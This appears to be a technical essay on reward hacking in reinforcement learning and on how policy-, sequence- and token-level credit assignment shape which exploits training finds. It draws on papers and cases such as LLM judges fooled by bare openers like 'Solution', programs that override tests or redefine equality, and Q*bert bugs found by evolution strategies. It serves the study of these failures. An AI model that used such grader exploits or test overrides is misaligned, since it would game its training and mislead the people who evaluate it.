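# Reward hacking under policy-level, sequence-level and token-level credit assignment

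## Credit assignment and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure. For example, nobody can read every line of reasoning in a training run, so an answer checker compares the last line of a solution with a stored answer. Similarly, a learned model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, because asking the person each time would be too expensive. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the training reward but fails the goal the reward stands in for. Each such behaviour is called an exploit. The grader is whatever produces the reward, whether a game score, unit tests, an answer checker or a learned model.

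*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model on questions with known answers, with a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the grader. The grader received the question, the reference answer and the response, and its yes or no became a reward of 1 or 0. In one run, the trained model stopped reasoning and produced only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader kept marking correct.

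*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*(x,y)$ for the true value of output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^*$. For the response "Solution", $\tilde r$ was 1 and $r^*$ was plainly 0.

The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two uses of the term. One is the exploitation of a training reward, and the other is "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests it has to pass. The two often coincide, but a model can game tasks even if no flawed reward taught it to. From here on, "reward hacking" means only the exploitation of training rewards, because credit assignment is part of training.

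### The credit assignment problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The policy is the trained system viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token, or to each possible next action in a game. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, and it can be long. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition, and cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. Training often scores the whole rollout with a single number at the end. Credit assignment is the rule that determines which parts of the rollout that number makes more or less likely.

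Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem in four steps and 200 tokens. Step one restates the problem, step two makes the key substitution, step three does the algebra and step four states the answer, which is correct and scores 1. Suppose also that the model had a one in eight chance of success before the substitution and was certain to succeed after it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) restarted a model from intermediate points in its own solutions and counted how often it reached the right answer. In the solution they print, a single step made the difference. Across a sample of competition problems, most steps barely changed the chance of success.

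### One score for the whole parameter set

Policy-level credit gives one fitness score to a complete set of parameters, or to a complete program, and makes no division among its actions. The main example for neural networks is evolution strategies (ES). Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\,\bigl(F_1\epsilon_1 + F_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + F_n\epsilon_n\bigr).$$

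Here $\theta$ is the list of the network's parameters. Each $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, and $\sigma$ sets how strong the noise is. There are $n$ noisy copies, $F_i$ is the total score of the copy with parameters $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each update adds a reward-weighted average of the noise to the parameters, which moves them towards the copies that scored well.

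Under this scheme, the 200-token solution is used only to evaluate the noisy copy that wrote it. Its score of 1 goes into $F_i$, possibly along with that copy's scores on other problems, and $F_i$ multiplies the noise in every parameter. The formula does not use token probabilities.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) extended the method to language models with billions of parameters in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, using only 30 noisy copies per update. They rescale the scores in each round to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fold the constant $1/\sigma$ into the learning rate. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the same update. Qiu and colleagues also make each copy always pick its most probable token, so that differences in score come from the parameter noise rather than from random sampling.

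Ignoring individual actions has a statistical benefit. Salimans and colleagues compare ES with methods that randomize the actions, on hard problems where no single action correlates much with the final score. The variance of the action-based gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions, $T$, while the corresponding term for ES does not depend on $T$.

### One score for the response

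Sequence-level credit applies one score equally to all the tokens of a response. The oldest version is REINFORCE, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives in full. For a single response with reward $R$ the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more likely after the text $s_t$ that precedes it. The advantage, $R-b$, is how much better the attempt scored than a baseline $b$, such as the average reward on that problem. A positive advantage makes every token in the response more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. With $b = 0.125$, each of the 200 tokens in the example gets an advantage of 0.875, so the tokens that restate the problem get as much credit as those that make the substitution.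 Over many rollouts this error partly averages out, because restatements also appear in failed attempts, which make them less likely. It takes many samples, however, to separate the substitution's effect on reward from that of the text that happened to appear with it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, builds the baseline from several responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

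$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Take eight responses to the example problem, of which only the four-step solution is correct. One reward is 1 and seven are 0.

- The mean is $1/8 = 0.125$.
- The variance is $(0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2)/8 = 0.109$, so the standard deviation is 0.331.
- Every token of the correct response gets $(1 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx +2.65$.
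- Every token of the other seven gets $(0 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx -0.38$.

The figures use the standard deviation formula given in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size $G$. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention. Dividing by $G-1$ instead gives about +2.47 and −0.35. If all eight responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

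An even split, four right and four wrong, gives advantages of +1 and −1. The lone success therefore gets more than two and a half times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias in the method, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the formula as giving the most weight to prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. That is true of the single response but not of the group, since the absolute advantages of the eight responses add up to 5.3 in the lopsided group and 8 in the even one. Without division by the standard deviation, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so dividing narrows the gap between the two prompts but does not reverse it. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which leaves advantages of +0.875 and −0.125 in the lopsided group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes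 a drawback of this change, which is that a problem only one attempt in eight solves may be the one most worth learning from.

The same arithmetic can also reinforce reward hacking. If seven genuine attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth response earns its point with the word "Solution", that word gets an advantage of +2.65. A rare exploit on a hard prompt therefore gets stronger reinforcement per response than a common one.

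Two other parts of GRPO affect what an exploit looks like. The usual implementation divides each response's contribution to the objective by the response's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty that each token gets in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this division may cause some of the growth in response length during GRPO training. Standard GRPO also penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of another model, usually the starting model.

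When all tokens in a response share one advantage, training can reinforce an error in a response that is mostly right. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. The query's other rewards outweigh the penalty for the error, so the update makes the whole query more likely, including the wrong column.

### Scores for steps and for tokens

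Step-level credit gives separate scores to the reasoning steps of a response. One way to get them is to ask how much each step changed the chance of success. If $V(s)$ is the model's chance of finishing correctly from the partial solution $s$, the advantage of step $k$ is

$$A_k = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k),$$

with the actual score in place of $V$ after the last step. In the example the chances run 0.125, 0.125, 1, 1 and the final score is 1. The four steps get 0, 0.875, 0 and 0. These add up to 0.875, which is the amount that REINFORCE gave to every token. The final score and the baseline are the same as before, and all the credit has moved to the tokens of the substitution.

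Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate $V$ by sampling several fresh continuations from each intermediate point and taking the share that succeed. They then assign each step's advantage to every token in that step. The original answer checker is still the only grader. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution, so using one adds a second grader, which may have its own flaws.

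Token-level credit goes further and gives each token its own learning signal. With $g_t$ for the gradient term of token $t$ in the REINFORCE formula, the update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,g_t .$$

The only change from REINFORCE is that the advantage now has the subscript $t$ and is inside the sum. The token-level signal can come from several sources. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard method for training chat models, uses a second network to predict $V$ after every token and computes $A_t$ from the changes in its predictions. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the response and a teacher model scores each of its tokens.

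PPO computes an advantage for each token, but these advantages may carry little information about individual tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's value networks on mathematics problems and found that they ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that if the predicted values are small compared with the final reward, most tokens get advantages of the same sign, roughly equal to the reward, and PPO behaves much like a sequence-level method. The paper argues that this raises the risk of reward hacking, because the few tokens or patterns that most affect a reward model's score can dominate the updates. This argument depends on the predicted values being small, and it concerns tendencies in the updates rather than counts of observed exploits.

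Assigning credit to the response, the step or the token also makes almost no difference when the response is only about one token long, as "Solution" is. The choice can matter more when the exploit is a small part of a long and otherwise ordinary response, such as one dishonest line in a working program. Sequence-level credit then reinforces the whole response, while accurate token-level credit would concentrate on the dishonest line.

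### Three meanings of "dense reward"

Researchers often describe a reward as dense or sparse, and the words run together three different properties.

In the first sense, a dense reward can give partial credit for a response. *VAPO* (2025) calls a reward model's output dense because it is a continuous value, for example from −4 to 4, whereas an answer checker returns only 0 or 1. In the second sense, a dense reward is assigned to particular places in the response. *ARCA* (2026) uses this sense when it surveys ways to make supervision denser than one reward at the end. In the third sense, a dense reward is a score from a learned model. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines "dense" reward-model scores with "sparse" verdicts from a checker, and Zhang likewise uses "dense" for a reward model that gives one number to an entire response.

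| Signal | Partial marks | Marks at places | Learned grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, right or wrong | no | no | no |
| Share of unit tests passed | yes | no | no |
| Preference model scoring a reply | yes | no | yes |
| Success rate of continuations from each step | yes | yes | no |
| Process reward model | yes | yes | yes |

Of the three properties in the table, only marking specific places in a response changes the level of credit, but the other two can also create exploits. With partial marks, a program that passes three out of ten tests by special-casing them earns some reward, whereas an all-or-nothing grader would give it none. *Hybrid Reinforcement* notes that learned reward models occasionally give high scores to incorrect answers. Replacing an answer checker with a process reward model changes all three properties at once, so any new exploits could come from the finer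 credit or from the new grader.

### Specificity and detectability

Specificity, one of two properties of an exploit worth comparing across levels of credit, is how narrowly the exploit depends on one particular flaw, format or input. A direct way to measure it is to change one of these and check whether the exploit still earns reward. Zhao and colleagues did this for their openers by swapping the grader. On one set of general questions, the bare phrase "Thought process:" got a false pass 67% of the time from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 73% from LLaMA3-70B, 29% from GPT-4o and 0.5% from Claude-4. They then trained new graders on 20,000 extra examples in which a response broke off after its first sentence and was labeled "incorrect". Those graders almost never passed the openers. The exploit therefore doesn't depend on the question, and it works on several graders, but it relies on a flaw that a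 modest amount of training data can fix. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* also mentions a far more specific exploit, in which a program redefines how its output compares with other objects so that every equality test comes out true. This works only where the tests rely on that comparison.

Detectability is how readily an exploit shows, and it can show in three ways.

- **In a single output.** Anyone who reads the response "Solution" can tell that it solves nothing. The redefined comparison is just as plain to a programmer who reads that line, though it may be one line among hundreds.
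- **In aggregate statistics.** In the run that Zhao and colleagues report, average response length fell below 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. A chart of either would have raised the alarm without anyone reading a response.
- **In a gap between the training reward and an independent test.** If the reward climbs while accuracy under a different grader stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training grader, even when each output looks normal.

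The independent test has to measure something the training grader does not. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed grader can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If fabricated reasoning ends in the right answer, a second answer checker will also accept it, so only a test of the reasoning would show a gap between the training score and the independent score.

Both broad and narrow hacks can be easy or hard to detect. The openers were broad and obvious. An argument padded with confident but empty steps may be broad, because it works on many graders, yet hard to spot, because it reads like ordinary work. A program that hard-codes the expected outputs of one test suite is narrow and easy to see in the source code, but it doesn't show up in the statistics if its length is normal.

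## When the level of credit changes the goal and when it changes only the search

Credit assignment can affect how specific or detectable an exploit is only by affecting which exploits training produces. A reasonable argument says that it has no such effect:

1. Whether a reward is hackable depends only on the training reward, the true goal and the set of available policies.
2. Moving from sequence-level to token-level credit leaves all three unchanged.
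3. Both levels estimate the same gradient, so on average they make the same update.
4. Training at either level therefore leads to the same exploits.

The argument holds under some conditions, and real training methods often break them.

### Hackability without credit assignment

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. Let $\tilde J(\pi)$ be the average training reward of policy $\pi$, and $J^*(\pi)$ its average true value. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

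$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

Reward hacking is possible when switching from a policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ would raise the training reward but lower the true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the training reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the training reward counts the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, no switch between cleaning plans raises the training reward while lowering the true value.

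This definition does not mention credit assignment. Skalse and colleagues ask only whether a reversed pair exists and make "no assumptions about the path through policy space" that training takes.

They also prove that reversed pairs are almost unavoidable if policies can act at random. Take two rewards that agree on the best and the worst policy, and consider mixtures that follow the best policy a set percentage of the time and the worst policy otherwise. Suppose a third policy scores the same as a 30% mixture on the training reward and the same as a 60% mixture on the true one. A 45% mixture then beats the third policy on the training reward and loses to it on the true reward. Two rewards avoid every such reversal only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

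A training method could affect whether a reward counts as hackable under the definition by changing the set of policies considered. The ES runs of Qiu and colleagues score only deterministic policies, whereas GRPO has to sample at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable training reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but the reward in use may still be hackable.

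Nearly every imperfect reward is hackable, so knowing that a reward is hackable helps little in predicting what a particular run will learn. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Which exploits appear depends on the training updates.

### Why coarse and fine credit share an average update

An estimate of the gradient is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true gradient. REINFORCE is unbiased with or without a baseline, because its gradient terms average to zero. For a given prompt,

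$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so changing the parameters must change them by amounts that add up to 0. Multiplying each of these amounts by a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response still gives a total of 0.

Suppose a policy writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and gets a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. If its one parameter is the log-odds of A, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.8 when it writes A and −0.2 when it writes B. Without a baseline, the updates are 0.8 and 0, and their average is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. With a baseline of 0.5, the updates are 0.4 and 0.1, and their average is still $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.16$, but the variance falls from 0.102 to 0.014. *The Optimal Token Baseline*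 (2026) makes the same point: the true gradient does not depend on the baseline, so the baseline can be chosen to minimize the variance.

*ResT* (2025) gives the same proof for a single token, showing that anything that does not depend on the choice of that token can serve as its baseline. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient term of token $t$ by the final reward $R$. Subtracting $V(s_t)$, the chance of success before the token, leaves the average gradient unchanged. Replacing $R$ with its average once the token is in place, $V(s_{t+1})$, also leaves it unchanged. The multiplier is then $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the exact token-level advantage. A uniform score for the whole response therefore gives the same average update as exact credit for each token.

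Treating the response as a single action rather than many makes no difference by itself. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) corrects an earlier statement on this point by writing out both versions of REINFORCE. The two formulas are identical for every sample if the only reward comes at the end.

Evolution strategies fit the argument less neatly, since they estimate the gradient of a score averaged over parameter noise, which smooths the objective.

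Implementations also depart from the theory. The software that generates responses often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the parameters, or uses an older version of the policy. Training code corrects for this mismatch with importance ratios, which divide a text's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that a ratio for the whole response gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, while separate ratios for each token give an unbiased estimate of an approximation to it. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that this approximation is accurate to first order when the two policies are close.

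Many implementations also clip extreme ratios. After clipping, the weighted gradient terms generally don't average to zero, so adding a constant to every reward can change the update. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group's mean reward restores invariance to such a constant for whole-response ratios but generally leaves a bias for token-level ratios. Two versions of GRPO with the same grader may therefore optimise slightly different objectives, although the analysis gives no reason to expect either to favour exploits.

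### Step rewards that change the objective

Adding rewards along the way makes a much larger change. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved farther off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and works through a simplified version. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and with enough repetitions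 it collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of step reward in 1999 that avoids this. It uses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number attached to each state, such as an estimate of progress. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ add up to

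$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If finished attempts have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every attempt at the same problem. The cancellation also works with $\gamma < 1$ if the shaping terms and the return use the same discount, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) specifies.

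In Klassen's bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each position along the route. A move forward still earns a reward of 2, but a move back now earns −4. Going forward and back therefore earns a total of −2, the same as without the bonus.

Klassen notes that potential-based shaping changes the value of any policy from a given state by exactly $-\Phi(s)$. The shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best policy for which the guarantee is usually stated, so every hackable pair stays hackable and no other pair becomes hackable. A bonus without this form replaces $\tilde J$ with a different function and can create new reversals. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which attempts score best, and that repeated step bonuses can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish.

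The step-level credit of Kazemnejad and colleagues passes this test. Its potential is the chance of success, reset to 0 once the solution is finished. In the earlier four-step solution, the last step receives a reward of 1 from the answer checker and the potential falls from 1 to 0, so the step's credit is 0, as before.

The potential must be zero at the end of an attempt, or shaping can change the goal. Suppose a training method uses a learned model's scores of the text so far as potentials and doesn't reset the last one to zero. The total for an attempt is then the outcome reward plus the learned score of the finished response, minus a constant, so a response can earn more if the learned model overrates it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this final zero as the only requirement on the potential when attempts have finite length.

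Sources disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential changes together with the policy. The algebra resolves part of this disagreement. If one fixed version of the potential scores an entire attempt, the intermediate terms still cancel, and later versions shift later attempts by a different constant. If the potential changes partway through an attempt, the terms cancel only if the same value is both added and subtracted.

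Language-model training can lose the guarantee in other ways. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool call by how much it improves the model's provisional answer, which is a difference of potentials. However, it applies this signal to whole attempts and normalizes it within GRPO's groups, so *TACO* presents the theorem as support for the design, not as a guarantee for the full method.

### The same objective with a different search

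Potential-based shaping can affect learning even though it doesn't change the objective. Some reinforcement learning methods keep a table of estimated values, called Q-values, for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start from the potential, so the shaping steers the learner's early search.

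A better search can also find exploits that were always available. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot, a standard test for learning algorithms, that learned to cartwheel when optimization improved. The gait exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

Credit assignment affects the search mostly through noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the credit that GRPO gives a token into the token's own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens in the response. In a long response, the other tokens' contributions can vary far more than the token's own. Jang counts $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of gradient terms that may vary together in a response of $T$ tokens, or 19,900 pairs for 200 tokens, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length.

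An invented example shows how this could affect exploits. Suppose half of all programs pass a set of tests honestly. One rare line overrides the tests, so any program containing it passes. Another rare line special-cases a common test input and raises the chance of passing from 50% to 60%. With a baseline of 0.5, the override line gets +0.5 every time it appears under both sequence-level and exact token-level credit. The special-case line gets +0.1 each time under exact token-level credit, but under sequence-level credit it gets +0.5 when the program passes and −0.5 when it fails. About 100 programs must contain the special-case line before its average sequence-level credit is two standard errors above zero.

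By this reasoning, coarse credit should favour exploits that succeed almost every time, while accurate fine-grained credit should also reinforce exploits with small effects. Coarse credit should also reinforce whatever text surrounds an early exploit, such as a comment or a formatting habit, until other attempts correct it. Early versions of an exploit could therefore contain quirks that aren't needed to exploit the flaw.

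If a method estimates fine-grained credit by sampling continuations, it needs about as many samples as coarse credit does to tell a 60% chance of success from a 50% chance. Neither fine nor coarse credit can reinforce an exploit that no attempt contains.

### Does sequence-level credit reinforce every token?

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the usual view that GRPO reinforces filler in a successful response as strongly as the step that made it succeed. This correctly describes the formula, but a batch contains many responses, and their updates interact.

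The simplest interaction occurs when several responses share an opening. In the earlier group of eight responses, the only correct one has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each. Suppose all eight begin with the same restatement of the problem. The advantages applied to each token of the restatement then add up to $2.65 - 7 \times 0.38$, which is zero apart from rounding. If only the correct response and one incorrect response share the opening, the sum is $2.65 - 0.38 = 2.27$, an average of about 1.13 per response.

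*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves the general result that GRPO with one reward per response has the same objective as a step-level method that gives each shared opening the average reward of the responses that begin with it. In the example, two responses share an opening and their average reward is 0.5, so the opening's credit is $(0.5 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx 1.13$. GRPO can discourage the opening of a successful response if most other responses with that opening fail. The proof assumes that every token has equal weight and that each batch produces one update. Dividing by response length, as the original GRPO does, would leave part of the restatement's credit uncancelled.

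*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) extends the idea to tokens in different contexts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured the probability of each token before and after single GRPO updates on mathematics problems. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the sign of the token's advantage, and the share of tokens that became more likely was similar in successful and failed responses. When they trained only on successful responses, this pattern largely disappeared.

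Their explanation starts from an approximation for the change in the log-probability of token $j$:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Bigl(A_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\ne j} A_k\, g_j\!\cdot g_k\Bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of tokens in the batch, $A_k$ the advantage of token $k$ and $g_k$ its gradient term. The dot product $g_j\cdot g_k$ measures how much an update for token $k$ also changes the probability of token $j$. Using only the network's last layer, Cheng and colleagues find that this effect is large mainly when the two tokens are the same word and the model was unsure of both. For identical tokens with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the dot product includes the factor $(1-p)(1-q)$, which is 0.49 when both are 0.3 but only 0.0001 when both are 0.99.

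In a test of this, removing random tokens from an update lowered the probability of a related token about half the time, as expected by chance. Removing identical, low-confidence tokens lowered it 75% of the time. The last-layer approximation and the full update gave nearly the same figures.

According to the cancellation hypothesis, tokens common to good and bad responses receive opposing pushes, while tokens typical of good responses keep their reinforcement. Training only on successes mostly strengthened formatting and template words, whereas GRPO shifted the reinforcement towards nouns, verbs and reasoning words such as conjunctions. When Cheng and colleagues sampled continuations with and without particular tokens, tokens that GRPO had made more likely raised the chance of success more than tokens it had suppressed, whether they came from good or bad responses. The average gap was small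 enough that the researchers plot it in thousandths.

They also changed how responses were grouped into training batches. Putting successes and failures into separate updates hurt performance. Keeping responses to the same prompt together, and balancing successes against failures, raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The 7B model's larger gain is partly due to stability, because its training collapsed without the changes. These results fit the hypothesis, but changing the batches also changes the size and noise of each update. All the experiments used mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

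Other measurements also show that uniform credit produces uneven changes. *What Broke & Why* compares token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics text, and finds that the 5% of tokens the original model was least certain about account for half of the total change. This is partly because the direct push on a sampled token is its advantage times one minus its probability, as *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows. With equal advantages, a token with probability 0.3 gets a push 70 times as large as one with probability 0.99, so a large change does not prove that the token helped.

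Cancellation also makes sequence-level credit more precise when it reinforces exploits. If eight programs are nearly identical and the only one that passes contains a dishonest line, the credit for the shared code largely cancels, while the dishonest line keeps its reinforcement. Cheng and colleagues measured a token's value with the training reward, so a token that triggers a grader's flaw would count as valuable. Sequence-level credit is this precise only when the same update includes comparable failures. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that training on one response per prompt provides no cancellation within the prompt.

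### Value estimates and replacement scores

Token-level credit can keep the outcome reward or replace it. A value estimate predicts the outcome reward, so it keeps the same goal and has the same flaws as the grader. If the grader accepts "Solution" as an answer, an accurate value estimate will rise when the model writes it.

In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained such a value model on mathematics problems. To evaluate a partial solution, the model takes as input other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. These attempts must be independent of the next token, for the same reason that a baseline must be. When the researchers gave a value model the attempt it was evaluating and that attempt's reward, it copied the reward, which would make every token's advantage zero.

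Manvi and colleagues used PPO, in which the setting $\lambda$ controls how much the advantages rely on the value model. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the advantages come mostly from the outcome, with the value model as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage is only the change in predicted value. On the 2025 AIME math competition, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0 reduced the score from 17.3% to 11.5% with a standard value model, but raised it from 16.6% to 29.3% with the new one. GRPO scored 19.0%.

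Inaccurate values can create an exploit at $\lambda = 0$, even though changes in predicted value have the form of potential-based shaping. Suppose that a confident phrase leaves the true chance of success at 0.5 but raises the predicted chance from 0.5 to 0.9. The phrase gets a credit of +0.4, and a correction averaging −0.4 falls on the last token, when the outcome is known. Potential-based shaping preserves the objective only if each token's credit includes all later rewards. At $\lambda = 0$, the phrase's credit leaves out the later correction, so training keeps reinforcing the phrase. The experiment by Manvi and colleagues was too short to test for this, since it made two passes over 1,024 stored attempts with a fixed value model.

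A process reward model scores whether each step is correct, whereas a value model predicts the eventual reward. The process reward model can bring the training reward closer to the true goal by giving no credit to fabricated reasoning that ends in the right answer. However, Sullivan and Koller describe learned process reward models as particularly susceptible to reward hacking, and Jang says token-level rewards for language models are often misspecified.

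### Three questions for each case

Three questions separate the effect of credit assignment from other changes:

- Did the objective change? Add up all the rewards for two complete attempts under each scheme. If the schemes can rank the attempts differently, they reward different behaviour. If credit ignores later rewards, equal totals are not enough, and errors in the value estimates count too.
- Did the search change? Two methods with the same objective may differ in noise, sampling, batch composition, starting point or length of training. Any of these can decide which exploit appears first.
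- Did the grader change? A new learned model, or a new prompt for an old one, brings new flaws. An exploit of those flaws says nothing about the level of credit unless the same grader was also used at another level.

Restarting a model from intermediate steps changes only the search if the original answer checker still scores the results. Replacing that checker with a process reward model can change the objective and the search as well as the grader.

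## Exploits found by evolution in games, simulators and programs

An evolutionary algorithm makes altered copies of candidate solutions, gives each copy a fitness score, and builds the next round from those that score well. A candidate may be a neural network, a program or the body of a simulated robot. Selection acts on the whole candidate, so credit is assigned at the policy level. Researchers have described many exploits that arose this way, mostly as single cases without a comparable run that assigned credit at another level.

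### Two exploits in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to change their colour while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks with about 1.7 million parameters on this and seven other games. They used canonical ES, a simpler relative of Salimans and colleagues' method. In each round, 798 noisy copies of the current network play one game each. The algorithm sorts the copies by score, keeps the best 50 and adds a weighted average of their noise to the parameters. The copy in position $j$ has a weight proportional to $\log 50.5 - \log j$, so the first copy gets about 8% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02%, whatever the gaps between their scores.

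In one solution, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the platform. The enemy follows and dies. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain another, so it can repeat the cycle. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) instead write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that the game fails to count the lost life.

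Another solution exploits a previously unreported bug. The agent completes the first level and then jumps between platforms, apparently at random. The platforms start to blink, the game does not advance to the next level, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000 and add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

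Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested each trained network in 30 games that began with a random number of idle moves. They made three training runs with canonical ES and three with their own version of the Salimans method. The mean scores and standard deviations after the longer training period were:

| Run | Canonical ES | Salimans method |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
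| Worst | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

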